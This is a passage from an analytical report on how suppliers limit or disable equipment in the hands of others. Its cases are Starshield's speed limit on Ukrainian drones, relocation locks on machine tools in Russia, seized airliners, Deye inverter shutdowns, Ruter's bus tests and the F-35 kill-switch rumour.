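Strike drones can reach their targets at low speed because the targets are stationary or slow, but the speed limit exposed the drones to air defences for longer. A 200-kilometre flight takes 75 minutes at the limit and about 37 at double that speed. *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories* (Myronyshena, 2026) cites two Ukrainian military sources, one of whom said that losses had been extremely high on some missions and that commanders had cancelled others. The FP-2, which carries up to 200 kilograms of explosives, was among the drones affected.

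These accounts all come from Ukrainians who wanted the limit lifted. They agree with one another and with the arithmetic, but nobody has published interception rates or drone losses from before and after the limit. The most dramatic testimony dates from the first days, when links were failing at much lower speeds. A commander of medium-range strikes compared the cut to a nuclear attack and said that all operations were on hold, though Stanciuc's account suggests he meant his own unit's strikes with the Hornet drone. Ukraine kept flying interceptors and strike drones throughout the autumn, at a higher cost.

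### Who set the limit

Almost everyone who could have ordered the limit has denied it or pointed to someone else. Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, did the same on 20 October, according to h.ua's *Обмеження Starshield і Starlink для України* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Who | What they said | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 October | Elon Musk | The US government owns and controls Starshield, and the military and ultimately the president decide on limits | Stanciuc |
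| 15 October | Two unnamed American officials and one Western official, speaking to Reuters | The order came from inside the White House | h.ua |
| 15 October | A senior American official | Trump never made such a request | h.ua |
| 17 October | Marco Rubio | Ukraine's terminals have no access to Starshield, and the White House gave no order | h.ua |
| 20 October | Pete Hegseth | Washington gave no order, and the provider may decide under its terms of service | h.ua |
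| 24 October | Elon Musk | Ukraine broke Starlink's terms by using it for attacks, and "that loophole was closed last week" | Silverman |
| 13 November | SpaceX, according to Zelensky | It is imposing no restrictions, and the fault is technical | Hourani |
| 2 December | Marco Rubio | Starshield is not operating in Ukraine because the contracts are unfinished | h.ua |

Musk's post of 24 October comes closest to an admission. It describes a deliberate act, and "last week" fits 14 October. But he did not withdraw his earlier statement. According to Vivdych (2026), in *Who capped Ukraine's Starshield?*, Musk says he restricted only Starlink, which would leave the government responsible for anything that happened to Starshield. NATO could not say who was responsible either.

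The senior official's denial covers only Trump. The White House did not answer when Reuters asked whether someone else there had given the order. Trump has also denied making any decision about Starlink in Ukraine, but Stanciuc cites an unnamed senior source who told The Telegraph that Musk and Trump "were both in it". Beskrestnov saw a link to politics from the start. On 13 October, hours before the failures began, Zelensky had said that Washington was threatening to withhold intelligence unless Ukraine stopped bombing Russian oil refineries. The timing is circumstantial evidence of a link.

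Some of the statements are consistent with each other if "Starshield" in Ukraine is an account setting. Beskrestnov calls it a military package, and The Insider describes it as a service used by Starlink terminals, though Trishkin maintains that it is a physically separate system. If someone removed the package, SpaceX's network would treat the terminals as commercial and apply the commercial ceiling. Rubio could then say that they had no Starshield access, Hegseth that nobody had altered Starshield itself, and Musk that SpaceX had only enforced its civilian rules. This is a guess, and it doesn't identify who removed the package or easily explain a ceiling that later applied only over occupied land.

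Rubio's claim about the contracts is also hard to reconcile with what Ukrainian officials say. In The Straits Times' *Ukraine's Starshield contract with US expires next year, diplomat says* (2026), a senior Ukrainian diplomat describes an existing contract with the American government that expires in 2027 and that Kyiv urgently wants to replace. Rubio may have meant the replacement contract, in which case his claim has little bearing on the terminals already in use.

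The terms-of-service argument also has problems. Ukrainian officials deny that their forces broke the rules, according to Scripps News' *Ukraine disputes Elon Musk's claim that its military violated Starlink's terms* (2026). Musk said the commercial service was for "civilian or defensive use". Silverman quotes stricter terms from Starlink's website, which say the product is not intended for offensive or defensive weaponry. Musk's version would allow shooting down a drone on its way to a power station, yet the ceiling affected interceptors most. If Ukraine's drones were using Starshield, as Ukraine says, the commercial terms should not have applied to them.

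In practice, Starshield allowed the government and the company to each name the other as responsible, although it was meant to make authority clearer by giving the decision to a government. Zelensky said on 27 November that SpaceX was responsible on the technical side, but that he did not know who had made the political decision.

### What Ukraine could and could not prove

A refusal of service and a fault look the same to the customer because the connection drops in both cases, so Ukraine ran tests to distinguish them. It drove vehicles with Starshield terminals into other European countries, where the terminals worked normally at speed, showing that they were not faulty. In November it tested the connection in different directions every day and got the same result each time.

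A rule in SpaceX's software was very likely blocking the connections. The threshold of 161 kilometres an hour equals 100 miles an hour, a round number in the units an American engineer would use, and a fault would be unlikely to occur at that exact speed. By late November the failures also followed the edge of occupied territory, which has no effect on radio waves.

They do not prove that anyone meant the rule to apply to Ukraine's military terminals. An engineer could have put the terminals in the wrong category by mistake, which would count as a technical issue. That explanation was plausible for the first few days, but much less so after Ukraine had reported the problem to SpaceX and the limit stayed for weeks. Ukraine could not determine from ground measurements who had asked for the rule. SpaceX and the American government hold the records that would show this.

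### A limit that needs a map

SpaceX's limits hurt Ukraine without cutting off all service. Soldiers in government-held towns kept their internet, and slow drones still flew. SpaceX blocked service only to terminals that were moving fast and, by late November, were also over occupied land. A supplier can impose such a narrow limit more easily than a blackout because it causes less outcry, spares hospitals, and lets the supplier truthfully say that the service is working.

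Someone also has to decide where the limits apply. Ukraine already could not use Starshield to guide attacks on targets inside Russia. Zelensky said that applying the speed limit to occupied territory as well partly treated that land as "not ours". He called this a very bad signal, according to 24 Канал's *Ограничение Starshield над всей Украиной, включая ТОТ* (2026). One of Myronyshena's sources, a senior member of the military, thought there had "clearly been a political decision" to hamper the system there.

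A supplier could draw the same line for other reasons, such as fear of escalation or a wish to deny the service to Russian troops with captured terminals. A speed limit would be a poor way to deny them service, since stationary terminals in Russian dugouts would stay connected. Whatever the motive, no boundary would have been neutral. A limit that starts at Ukraine's legal border lets Ukraine use the service to fight for its occupied regions, while one that starts at the front line hampers that fight. SpaceX faced the same choice over Crimea in 2022.

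### Reducing the dependence on SpaceX

Ukraine's fastest remedy was political pressure. Zelensky complained publicly, American senators called for closer scrutiny of SpaceX, and by his account full service returned ten days after the first failures. Pressure was less effective in November, though the limit shrank to occupied territory. Jim Himes, a senior Democrat in the House of Representatives, threatened to block funding for the company, according to h.ua. Russian units did not have this remedy in February because SpaceX had never sold them anything, so they had no standing to complain.

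Ukrainian drones already have some alternatives to Starlink. Those flying into Russia, where Starlink does not work, switch to other links near the border, including local mobile networks accessed with Russian SIM cards, Trishkin told The Insider. Drones can also relay signals to one another, but some of the Hornet strikes that stopped in October used this method. One drone carried the Starlink terminal for the whole group, which reduced the number of terminals needed but left every drone dependent on that one.

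Replacing Starlink's satellites is slower. In 2025 Ukrainian officials were looking at GOVSATCOM, a European Union project that pools government and commercial satellite capacity, according to Mishchenko. Much of that capacity is on geostationary satellites, which are too far away to be used for steering interceptors. One senior official told Reuters that an alternative "takes time, it takes money", whereas Starlink was already working.

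The closest European equivalent to Starlink is OneWeb, a network of more than 600 satellites owned by the French company Eutelsat. They orbit at about 1,200 kilometres, low enough that the signal delay is short enough to steer a drone. Germany has paid for Ukraine to use OneWeb, but in April 2025 Eutelsat said it had fewer than 1,000 terminals there. Mishchenko says Ukraine had received more than 50,000 Starlink terminals by then. OneWeb terminals also cost up to $10,000 each at the time, compared with about $600 for Starlink, and their larger antennas suit vehicles and command posts better than small drones. The EU's planned network, IRIS², will have around 290 satellites and is not due to enter full service until about 2030.

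Some European governments that worry about dependence on Starlink also help pay for it. Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, said in 2025 that his country spends about $50 million a year on Ukraine's Starlink service, and warned that it would look for other suppliers if SpaceX proved unreliable. When the limits appeared in October 2026, he publicly asked Musk whether he was "playing politics" with his products again.

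Ukraine would still depend on foreign permission if it moved to a European network such as Eutelsat's. The French state is Eutelsat's largest shareholder, and it could disagree with Ukraine about which targets to strike. Ukraine would be safer with two networks under different governments, provided its drones could switch between them in flight.

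## Machine tools, compressors and airliners kept in Russia

Ukraine could lobby Washington when its satellite service failed, but Russian factories and airlines have had little hope of regaining their Western suppliers' support since 2022. They have run foreign equipment without the makers' help for nearly five years. Some of that equipment has a built-in lock that can disable it. The several hundred foreign-owned airliners that Russia kept have no known remote shut-off, so they show what happens when suppliers can only withdraw support.

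### How a relocation lock works

A machine tool cuts metal into parts. In a computer-controlled (CNC) machine, software moves the cutting tool along a programmed path. Advanced models can move the tool and the workpiece along five axes at once to make complicated curved shapes. The same machine can make pump parts or missile parts, so governments license exports of the more precise models for a particular buyer and purpose, but the buyer may later resell the machine or go bankrupt.

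Makers introduced relocation locks to close this gap. If a sensor detects that the machine has moved, the control computer blocks operation until the owner enters a code from the maker. American Machinist's *Yamazaki Initiative Supports Social Responsibility and Export Compliance* reported that the American arm of Mazak, a Japanese maker, had begun fitting these sensors to all its new machines. Its president recognised that some customers might be reluctant to buy a machine they could not move without permission.

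The German-Japanese group DMG Mori uses a relocation lock based on GPS. According to DMG Mori, authorised export-control staff must register the installation site before a machine will run. *For Users of Machine Tools made in Japan* (2024), a notice from the Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association, warns that excessive vibration can also trigger a relocation lock. An earthquake or a knock from a forklift could presumably lock a lawful owner's machine until the owner receives a code to restart it.

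A relocation lock works like a geofence built into the machine, combined with a permission that lasts until the machine is next moved. Like the locks on the Polish trains, it works offline, but it has no effect on a machine that stays where the maker installed it. A Russian arms plant that legally bought a machine in 2019 and never moved it could keep using it after the invasion, even if the maker objected.

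### Machine tools in Russian arms plants

In October 2025 StateWatch, a Ukrainian research group, counted 1,400 Western machine tools at 160 Russian arms plants and judged that about 80 percent had probably arrived before the full-scale invasion. The other 280 or so may have come later. Ukrainska Pravda's *Machine tools for war* (2026) describes a Russian buying campaign in the European Union between 2017 and 2021, in which about half the machines came from Germany. According to StateWatch, Ukrainian military intelligence has identified 148 DMG Mori machines in Russia, more than from any other German maker. StateWatch and Ukrainska Pravda both want tighter controls, and they can count only the machines they identify, so the true total may be higher.

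Russia has kept importing machines through intermediaries. Ukrainska Pravda traced equipment from DMG Mori's factory in Pleszew, Poland, which makes lathes and milling machines. VSquare, a Central European network of investigative journalists, reports that Turkish firms handle the transport, fill in the export declarations and accept payment in roubles. It cites estimates that about 70 percent of the CNC machines in Russia are imported and that as many as 80 percent of all machines go to the military.

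DMG Mori (2024) denied any part in illegal exports but said it could not rule out that third parties had sent its machines or parts to Russia. In a later statement in Militarnyi's *Turkish Intermediaries Facilitate Supply of European Machine Tools to Russia's Defense Industry*, the company said it had fitted its relocation lock to every new machine since 1 January 2024. It cannot track or control older machines that lack the lock. A DMG Mori machine in a Russian plant therefore proves that export controls failed, but only if the machine had a lock does it also show that someone bypassed it.

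If an intermediary buys a locked machine and the maker unlocks it for a workshop in Turkey, moving it on to Russia will trigger the sensor again. The Russian buyer then has to trick the maker into issuing another code, find someone who can defeat the lock, or replace the control system. Some makers also issue an activation key only after delivery, which gives them another chance to check where the machine is.

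Russia has people with the expertise to remove the locks. Former DMG Mori employees supply machine tools to Russian defence enterprises, according to Leave Russia, a database that tracks foreign companies' exits. Experienced installers would know the machines well, though the database contains no report that they have removed any locks.

Trade records can show that a machine entered Russia but not that it is running. Repeated purchases are some evidence that the machines work, because arms plants would presumably stop buying machines they could not start. But the public record contains little direct proof of a particular locked machine running in a Russian plant, or of how long it took to get one working.

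Even working machines need cutting tools, spindles and electronic parts. The Insider's *Frozen accounts, fake parts, failed deliveries* examined Russian court records and found suppliers, contractors and intermediaries suing one another over faulty components for the defence industry. Many of the parts were Chinese copies sold as Western brands. Banks in Central Asia and Turkey were also closing accounts that the trade relied on. Because these are disputes between Russian companies, they are better evidence of the difficulties than statements by Western officials, but they cover only deals that went badly enough to reach court.

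### DMG Mori's factory in Ulyanovsk

DMG Mori also owned a Russian factory, opened in 2015 in the Volga city of Ulyanovsk, that made lathes and milling machines. The company announced soon after the invasion that it was idling the plant, and in 2023 it repeated that it had ended production, sales and service in Russia at the start of the war.

The Russian investigative outlet Agentstvo disputed this. Its report *Russian military-industrial complex continued receiving German machine tools* found that DMG Mori's two Russian subsidiaries still had 92 employees at the end of 2022 and that their revenue had fallen by only half. A source close to the Russian management said the plant had begun assembling at least 200 machines from parts it already held. *One of the world's largest machine tool manufacturers* (2024), a joint investigation by Agentstvo and the German broadcaster MDR, later cited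 documents suggesting that sales had continued until the Russian state took over. MDR's own report, *Machines from German company apparently still traded in Russia* (Grothe, 2024), found that traders had resold 122 machines made in Russia. DMG Mori condemned the sales and said it had lost control.

The Russian state took over DMG Mori's Ulyanovsk machine tool plant on 19 February 2024. President Vladimir Putin's decree put all the shares under the temporary management of Rosimushchestvo, the federal property agency, according to Interfax's *Russia gains temporary management of DMG MORI machine tool plant*. A sanctions listing in the OpenSanctions database calls this a compulsory transfer of ownership and control. www1.ru's *Ulyanovsk Machine Tool Plant Resumes Operations After Transfer to the State* (2024) says that DMG Mori transferred the plant, which makes the seizure sound voluntary.

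According to www1.ru, restarting the plant took more than six months. In October 2024 it had 39 machining centres and was gathering components for 15 machines. Managers planned to make 35 machines that year and 250 in 2025, while the regional government looked for new component suppliers. These figures were targets. Leave Russia records a rise in revenue for 2024, but that does not show how many machines the plant built. If Agentstvo's source was right that the plant had assembled 200 machines from leftover parts, its first target under state control, 35 machines, was much lower.

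Russia was also expanding its own production. According to StateWatch, Russian media expected the arms maker Kalashnikov to double its machine-tool output to about 320 in 2024, and the state group Rostec announced a further 25 percent increase in the first half of 2025. Rostec has named Kalashnikov the only official Russian maker of one lathe model for instrument-making and engineering plants. Such a lathe can replace some imported machines, but not a five-axis milling machine.

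### The story of the Austrian compressors

Compressor stations push gas along pipelines, and technicians often monitor remote stations from a distance. According to a story from 2019, someone shut off Austrian-made compressors in Russia by satellite. No original statement naming the speaker, site or compressor type has surfaced in Russian, English or German, nor has a reply from an Austrian manufacturer or any independent confirmation. The story may be based on a real incident, but it is much weaker evidence than the Melitopol report, in which a witness at least told reporters where the machines were.

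Such a shutdown is technically possible. If a satellite link lets the maker adjust a compressor as well as read its sensors, the maker could use the link to send a shut-off command. But an operator whose compressors had stopped would have had control logs, repair records and complaints to the supplier as evidence. It would also have had good reason to publish them, because Russian officials were then pressing energy companies to give up foreign software.

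Realnoe Vremya's *At cyber crossroads*, a sponsored article about a power company in the Russian republic of Tatarstan, describes how this campaign developed. In 2015 officials asked whether a manufacturer could take control of a turbine through its data link, and the industry assured them that the link was safe. In 2017 Andrey Cherezov, a deputy energy minister, said that sending data abroad made it possible to control power equipment remotely and even disable it, and that foreign manufacturers did not deny this. The ministry wanted suppliers to disclose their equipment's control codes, and an order requiring checks for hidden functions was due to take effect in August 2019.

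Mikhail Lifshits, chairman of the Russian company ROTEC, told Realnoe Vremya that a foreign software supplier could shut down a power unit. He said his own engineers were "literally sitting in the brains of the turbine". ROTEC sells a rival monitoring system, so he stood to gain from fears about foreign software, but he was also describing what his own product could do. Neither he nor Cherezov gave an example of a foreign maker disabling Russian equipment.

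The alarm in 2017 followed a better-documented dispute over turbines. Siemens had sold four gas turbines for a power station in southern Russia, but its customer moved them to Crimea, where European sanctions forbade their use. Siemens said this broke the contract and sued in Moscow without success. Nobody is known to have tried to lock the turbines remotely. Rostec started them without Siemens, and Crimea's new power stations began supplying electricity in 2018. In the same article, an engineer describes starting similar turbines elsewhere in Russia with software his company wrote once the warranty ran out.

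The withdrawal of support from the gas industry has also had less visible effect than some reports predicted. *Baker Hughes Withdraws From Russia's LNG Projects* (The Moscow Times, June 2022), citing the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reported that the American company Baker Hughes had recalled its engineers from the gas liquefaction plants at Sakhalin-2 and Yamal and stopped deliveries to Arctic LNG-2, which was still under construction. *Russian gas exports at risk due to lack of spare parts* (Mind, 2023), also citing Kommersant, reported that new American sanctions had cut off gas turbine parts and could reduce exports to China and Turkey.

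Sakhalin-2 and Yamal kept exporting. Gazprom announced in December 2024 that its Power of Siberia pipeline to China had reached its full planned capacity. Large turbines can run for a long time between overhauls, and operators keep spares, so a loss of parts in 2023 might not have affected operations by then. Arctic LNG-2 was more exposed because it was still waiting for equipment. Its owner, Novatek, turned to a Chinese maker for replacement turbines and started the first production line in December 2023. Sanctions on the plant's gas and the tankers carrying it then kept sales very low for more than a year, so it is hard to tell how much the loss of Baker Hughes affected the plant.

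### How Russia kept the airliners

Russian airlines leased most of their Western jets. When the invasion began, the aviation data company Cirium counted 515 jets, worth about $10 billion, on lease from foreign owners. The European Union banned the supply of aircraft and parts and gave leasing companies until 28 March 2022 to end their contracts. Airbus and Boeing stopped supplying parts and technical support in early March. On 12 March Bermuda, whose aircraft register included most of the jets, suspended their airworthiness certificates because it could no longer oversee their maintenance.

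Flying an aircraft without a certificate is illegal in most of the world, but nothing in the aircraft prevents it. Russia banned the export of the jets, let airlines add them to the Russian register and issued its own certificates. Owners recovered some aircraft that were outside the country or that crews had flown out in time. The largest lessor, the Irish company AerCap, recovered 22 aircraft but lost 113. Most estimates put the total that stayed in Russia above 400.

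The airlines then had to maintain their aircraft without the manufacturers' support. Mechanics inspect and replace parts at fixed intervals, and some engine parts have a strict limit on the number of flights. Pilots need navigation data that suppliers revise every 28 days. An airliner can still take off with old data or an overdue part, so flights do not stop when support ends, but the airline has to accept more risk or find another supplier.

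Reuters examined customs records and reported in August 2023 that at least $1.2 billion worth of aircraft parts had reached Russian airlines between May 2022 and June 2023, through countries including the United Arab Emirates, Turkey, China, Tajikistan and Kyrgyzstan. That is more than $80 million a month, although the records do not show how much of it was extra profit for intermediaries. Aeroflot, the state-controlled airline, also sent an Airbus A330 for maintenance in Iran, where engineers have kept embargoed aircraft flying for decades.

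Airlines also took parts from their own jets. Reuters reported in August 2022 that Aeroflot was dismantling an almost new Airbus A350 and taking equipment from some Boeing 737s and Airbus A320s. The government had advised airlines to use some aircraft for parts so that the rest could fly until at least 2025.

Newer models seem to have been affected most. In October 2024 the newspaper Izvestia reported that 34 of Russia's 66 Airbus A320neo and A321neo jets were out of service, largely because of trouble with their Pratt & Whitney engines. Faults in the same engines grounded hundreds of jets in other countries, so sanctions did not cause the original problem. But Russian airlines, unlike those elsewhere, could not send their engines to the maker's approved workshops.

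Most of the jets nevertheless stayed in use. 4 Pump Court (2025), a London barristers' chambers, wrote in June that most of the 147 aircraft in a large insurance case were still in Russia and carrying passengers. The exact number of seized jets still flying is uncertain because figures for the Russian fleet usually count them together with foreign-built aircraft that Russian companies own. Russian airlines carried about 112 million passengers in 2024, roughly as many as in 2021.

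### What the safety record can show

By June 2025, more than three years after the seizure, no Western-built jet flown by a Russian airline had crashed with loss of life. This is reassuring for passengers but says little about maintenance, because fatal crashes are so rare. Suppose that these jets made two million flights in that time, and that a normally maintained fleet has one fatal crash in every five million flights, which is close to the world average. The expected number of crashes is then

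2,000,000 / 5,000,000 = 0.4,

and the chance of having none is e^(−0.4), or about 67%. If poor maintenance had tripled the danger, the expected number would be 1.2 and the chance of having none would still be e^(−1.2), about 30%. A clean record over three years is therefore weak evidence against even a large increase in risk.

Counts of minor incidents provide more data but are harder to interpret. Independent Russian journalists reported a sharp rise in aircraft malfunctions in 2023, but they were also paying more attention to malfunctions. Airlines under political pressure may report fewer faults, and some of the aircraft counted are Russian-made. The An-24 that crashed in the Russian Far East in July 2025, killing all 48 people on board, was a Soviet design.

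A single accident can also have several causes. In September 2023 an Airbus A320 of Ural Airlines lost pressure in one of its hydraulic systems on the way to Omsk. The crew turned towards Novosibirsk, ran short of fuel and landed in a field. Everyone survived, but the airline lost the jet. A shortage of parts might have caused the hydraulic failure, though nobody has established that it did. It would not explain the decision to fly to a more distant airport without enough fuel.

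### Who paid for the lost aircraft

The owners claimed on their insurance, and the insurers disputed whether the aircraft were lost and which policies should pay. The High Court in London ruled on six of these cases together after a five-month trial. In his summary of *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims* (Butcher, 2025), the judge put the insured value of the 147 aircraft and 16 separate engines at more than $4.5 billion. He held that the owners had lost the aircraft when Russia banned their export in March 2022, although most were still flying when he gave judgment.

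Insurance Journal's *Insurers Must Pay Up for Jets Seized by Russia, UK Judge Rules* (2025) reports that the owners could recover under their war-risk cover but not their all-risks cover. The difference mattered because war-risk cover often had a lower limit. AerCap could recover just over $1 billion of the roughly $2 billion it had sought, according to City AM's *High Court rules aircraft lenders can recover loss from planes*. Some owners had settled before or during the trial, and the court later rejected the war-risk insurers' attempt to appeal, according to *Russian aviation dispute*, an account of the case by the law firm Browne Jacobson.

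Russia also paid for some of the jets. In September 2023 AerCap announced that it had received $645 million from a Russian insurer for 17 aircraft and five engines it had leased to Aeroflot and a subsidiary. The Russian state supplied money for such settlements from its National Wealth Fund. The airlines could then fly those jets abroad without fear that a foreign court would seize them for the old owner. In March 2022 Russia's transport minister had said that other countries were holding 78 Russian-operated aircraft, and the danger of losing more had kept many of the seized jets on domestic routes.

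### What running without the makers cost

| Equipment | What suppliers did | How Russia kept it running | Known costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine tools | Fitted relocation locks to newer machines; ended sales and service | Used machines already in place; imported others through intermediaries | Fake parts, blocked payments, a seized factory that took more than six months to restart |
| Gas turbines and compressors | Withdrew engineers and parts; the 2019 shut-off is unconfirmed | Wrote new control software; bought Chinese turbines | Redesign of an unfinished plant; long-term wear unknown |
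| Leased airliners | Ended leases, parts and technical support | Re-registered the jets; bought parts abroad; dismantled some aircraft | At least $1.2 billion of parts in 14 months, grounded jets, payments to owners |

Machine tools are the only equipment in the table with a confirmed lock, but the lock's effect is harder to see than the effects of measures against the other equipment. Most of the machines StateWatch counted had probably reached Russia before the war, and many of the later ones may have been too old to have a lock. The airliners are much better evidence of what a state can do, because anyone can see whether a jet is flying and insurers had to establish in court what had happened to the planes.

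Passenger numbers can hold steady while an airline's fleet shrinks and wears out. Suppose an airline has 100 jets that each fly eight hours a day. If it dismantles 20 for parts, it can keep the same timetable by flying the other 80 for ten hours each, but it has fewer spare jets when one breaks down, and the remaining jets wear out 25 percent faster. In 2025 the head of Russia's aviation regulator expected airlines to retire about 110 foreign-built aircraft by 2030. Russia cannot buy new ones from Airbus or Boeing, and its own replacements are years late.

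Against these costs, Russia gained the use of about $10 billion worth of aircraft, and its airlines stopped sending most of the rent abroad. The owners and their insurers bore much of the initial loss. For the first few years, keeping the jets may even have cost Russia less than leasing them normally. Whether Russia gains overall will depend on how quickly they wear out.

Unlike an airline, an arms plant cannot make up for lost time by working its machines harder if they already run day and night. If a machine arrives six months late because the buyer had to find an intermediary and then someone to unlock it, the plant loses six months of that machine's output, even if it runs perfectly afterwards. Nobody outside Russia has the delivery and installation dates that would show how often this happened.

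## Inverters, buses and fighter jets in trade and alliance disputes

Russia's airlines and arms plants had to make do with the foreign equipment they already held. A buyer in peacetime has more choices, because it owns its equipment lawfully and can buy from another supplier next time. Most recent peacetime disputes have been about what a supplier might be able to do, but in one, in November 2024, solar inverters from the Chinese company Deye stopped working.

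### The Deye inverters

An inverter converts the direct current from solar panels or a battery into the alternating current that household appliances need. On 15 November 2024, some owners of Deye inverters lost power and found a message on the screen. The message, quoted by the online magazine Public, read "This inverter is not allowed use at Pakistan/USA/UK," followed by a request to return the device to the supplier. *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan*, a German blogger's account on BornCity, adds that the screen gave a contact for each country.

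The trouble seems to have come from a dispute over sales territory. Deye makes inverters for Sol-Ark, which sells them in the United States under its own name and, according to BornCity, has had the exclusive right to do so since 2018. Other companies imported Deye-branded inverters, and Sol-Ark went to court to enforce its rights. Some owners may not have known they had bought unauthorised imports. In *Sol-ark counterfeit inverters bricking*, on an electricians' forum, the Ohio installer solarken passed on reports from people who thought they had bought genuine Sol-Ark units from American distributors.

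The message pointed American owners to Sol-Ark, which made the company look responsible. Sol-Ark denied this in heise online's *Photovoltaics*, saying that it had no control over Deye's actions and that the inverters were not its products.

Deye told heise online that only "a few inverters" had shown the message, all of them in the United States. It said its inverters regularly check whether they are authorised and that the message appears automatically when the check fails. It cited safety as the reason, saying the units were not certified to American UL standards and that its contracts barred distributors from selling them in the United States. It also denied remotely controlling any device.

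Parts of this account are doubtful. BornCity collected owners' reports from Canada, Panama and Costa Rica, and the message itself mentioned Pakistan and Britain. The point about safety certificates may well be true, but a missing certificate would not explain the references to exclusivity agreements in the inverters' messages, which EG4 Electronics (2024), a rival supplier, reported four days after the shutdown.

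Deye's denial depends on a narrow meaning of "remote control". An automatic check can disable inverters without anyone sending a command at the time, but someone still has to write the rule and decide which inverters will fail it. BornCity understood from Sol-Ark's statement that inverters without an internet connection kept working, which suggests that the others received the rule, or a list of unauthorised units, online. If so, the control failed open, meaning that it left inverters running when it could not reach them. Another member of the electricians' forum doubted that any of their customers had connected their Sol-Ark inverters, because they did not care about the feature.

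No independent source has published a count of the disabled inverters. Deye put the number at "a few". The Washington Post's *Chinese-made solar inverters could be weaponized against U.S., experts say* cites a US congressional commission that was no more precise, putting the American number at "several".

It is also unclear how many owners got their power back, or how. Deye advised them to contact the seller or Deye for approval. Sol-Ark offered them equivalent inverters at a reduced price until the end of the year. A German with a house in Costa Rica commented on BornCity's article that Deye had supplied an unlock code after 16 days, during which the house had neither power nor water. The owner also reported then finding different firmware on the inverter, which would fit a lock delivered as a software update. This is one unverified comment, but if it is right, Deye could reverse the lock.

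An owner who keeps an inverter online and blocks only some of the maker's addresses has less protection. Deye had earlier sold small inverters in Germany without a safety relay that German rules required. It offered owners a free external relay and then released firmware that would not let the inverter run without one. Some owners blocked Deye's update servers in their home routers instead of fitting the relay. heise online's *Balcony power plants* reports that the updates apparently arrived from other addresses, and these inverters stopped feeding power into the grid. Deye was enforcing a safety rule, but the same method would work for any other purpose.

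### Undocumented radios in Chinese inverters

Six months after the Deye shutdown, Reuters reported that American experts who take grid equipment apart had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese inverters. The story, which TechCentral reprinted on 14 May 2025, cited two unnamed people, one of whom said that batteries from several Chinese suppliers also contained such devices, including cellular radios. Utilities usually put a firewall between their inverters and the internet to stop them from communicating directly with China, but a hidden radio could bypass it.

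The two people would not name the manufacturers or say how many devices the experts had found, and Reuters could not establish how many inverters the experts had opened. No model number or technical description has surfaced since. In *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*, the security expert Schneier (2025) called the Reuters article "short on fact and long on innuendo".

The US Department of Energy then had its national laboratories inspect about 30 inverters. Its analysis, dated 20 January 2026, found "no definitive evidence" of malicious wireless functions. Two inverters differed from their documentation, in ways the department judged harmless and unintentional. The department gave the analysis to energy companies but did not publish it. The public details come from Groom, who saw it for Reuters, and from pv magazine's *U.S. authorities find no definitive evidence of hidden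 devices* (2026). According to pv magazine, the department noted that documentation often lists only the communication features that are switched on. An unused radio on a standard circuit board could therefore look like a secret one.

A sample of 30 cannot rule out a dangerous number of hidden radios. Experts told Reuters that someone who controlled 3 to 4 gigawatts of Europe's power, about the output of three or four nuclear reactors, could disrupt supplies widely. A European manufacturers' group estimates that more than 200 gigawatts of the continent's solar capacity runs through Chinese-made inverters, and 4 gigawatts is only 2 percent of that. If 2 percent of all inverters had a hidden radio, the chance that a random sample of 30 would include none of them is

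0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55,

or slightly better than even. The department tested inverters in the United States and may not have chosen them at random, so the figure is only an illustration. Still, its analysis gives numbers and the original story does not, and it found nothing to support the talk of sabotage.

A supplier may not need a hidden radio to shut down a device. Deye's inverters were apparently shut down through the ordinary internet connection their owners had set up. The department also noted that any device that can communicate carries some risk of remote access, and that tampering with one inverter is unlikely to affect the whole grid. An attacker would have to coordinate many sites, which is harder.

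In a letter to the commerce secretary released by the Office of Rep. Russ Fulcher (2025), Republican lawmakers nonetheless wrote that the Reuters investigation had "revealed" undisclosed devices in inverters across the country. A separate alarm in Denmark over suspicious components in imported energy equipment turned out to be unrelated to solar power. According to DW, no one is known to have used Chinese-made inverters to shut down part of a European grid.

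### Ruter's bus tests

Ruter, which runs public transport in Oslo and the surrounding county of Akershus, tested two of its own electric buses and published the results. The tests took place in August 2025 inside a mountain, where the rock kept out external signals. One was a new bus from the Chinese maker Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch maker VDL.

Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* explains that the Yutong bus could receive software updates over the air, while the Dutch bus could not. Yutong could also reach the control system for its bus's battery and power supply through a mobile connection that used a Romanian SIM card. Ruter concluded that Yutong could "in theory" stop the bus or make it unusable. The cameras on the buses were not connected to the internet, so Ruter saw no risk of anyone watching passengers through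 them. Experts also found security flaws in a Chinese update platform that Yutong uses, but the platform's provider has since fixed them.

Ruter does not claim that anyone stopped a bus this way, during the test or in service. Fortune (2025) opened by saying the test had shown that the manufacturer could turn the buses off, and gave Ruter's more cautious wording later. The comparison with the Dutch bus shows less about China than it seems to, because that bus was three years older and a newer one might also accept remote updates. Sustainable Bus' *Ruter identifies cybersecurity risks in connected electric buses during tests* treats the problem as one of modern buses in general.

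Only part of Yutong's reply is available. Particle News, an automated news digest, reports that the company disputed having any remote control of the steering. Ruter had described the risk that the maker could immobilise a bus by cutting its power, which would not require control of the steering. Ruter's published account does not mention steering.

The remedy was fairly simple because the bus has only one connection to the outside world. Ruter can cut it, or hold back incoming updates and inspect them before they reach the bus. According to Particle News, about 850 Yutong buses in Norway had this connection, and operators could also have the SIM card removed. Ruter expects later models to be harder to isolate because driver-assistance systems will link more of the bus's functions together, so it wants stricter rules before it buys them.

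### The F-35 and its supposed kill switch

The F-35 is a stealth fighter that the American company Lockheed Martin builds for the United States and its allies. Twenty countries have joined the programme. In early 2025 a rumour spread that the United States could switch off exported F-35s. According to The Defense Post's *Pentagon Dismisses Claims of Remote ‘Kill Switch’ in Exported F-35s*, it surfaced after President Trump announced a halt to military aid and intelligence sharing with Ukraine. Lockheed Martin's *There Is No Kill Switch* traces it to unsubstantiated social media posts.

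Switzerland's defence department said on 7 March that nobody could remotely control or block the F-35, and that Switzerland needed no one's consent to use it in its own defence. Lockheed Martin circulated the Swiss and Belgian rebuttals the next day. On 18 March the Pentagon office that runs the F-35 programme said, "There is no kill switch." All of them had a reason to deny the rumour, including the Swiss, who were defending a controversial purchase. Still, no evidence for a switch has appeared, as TWZ's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* also stresses. The case for one is much weaker than the case for ASML's shut-off, which at least rests on people who described an assurance.

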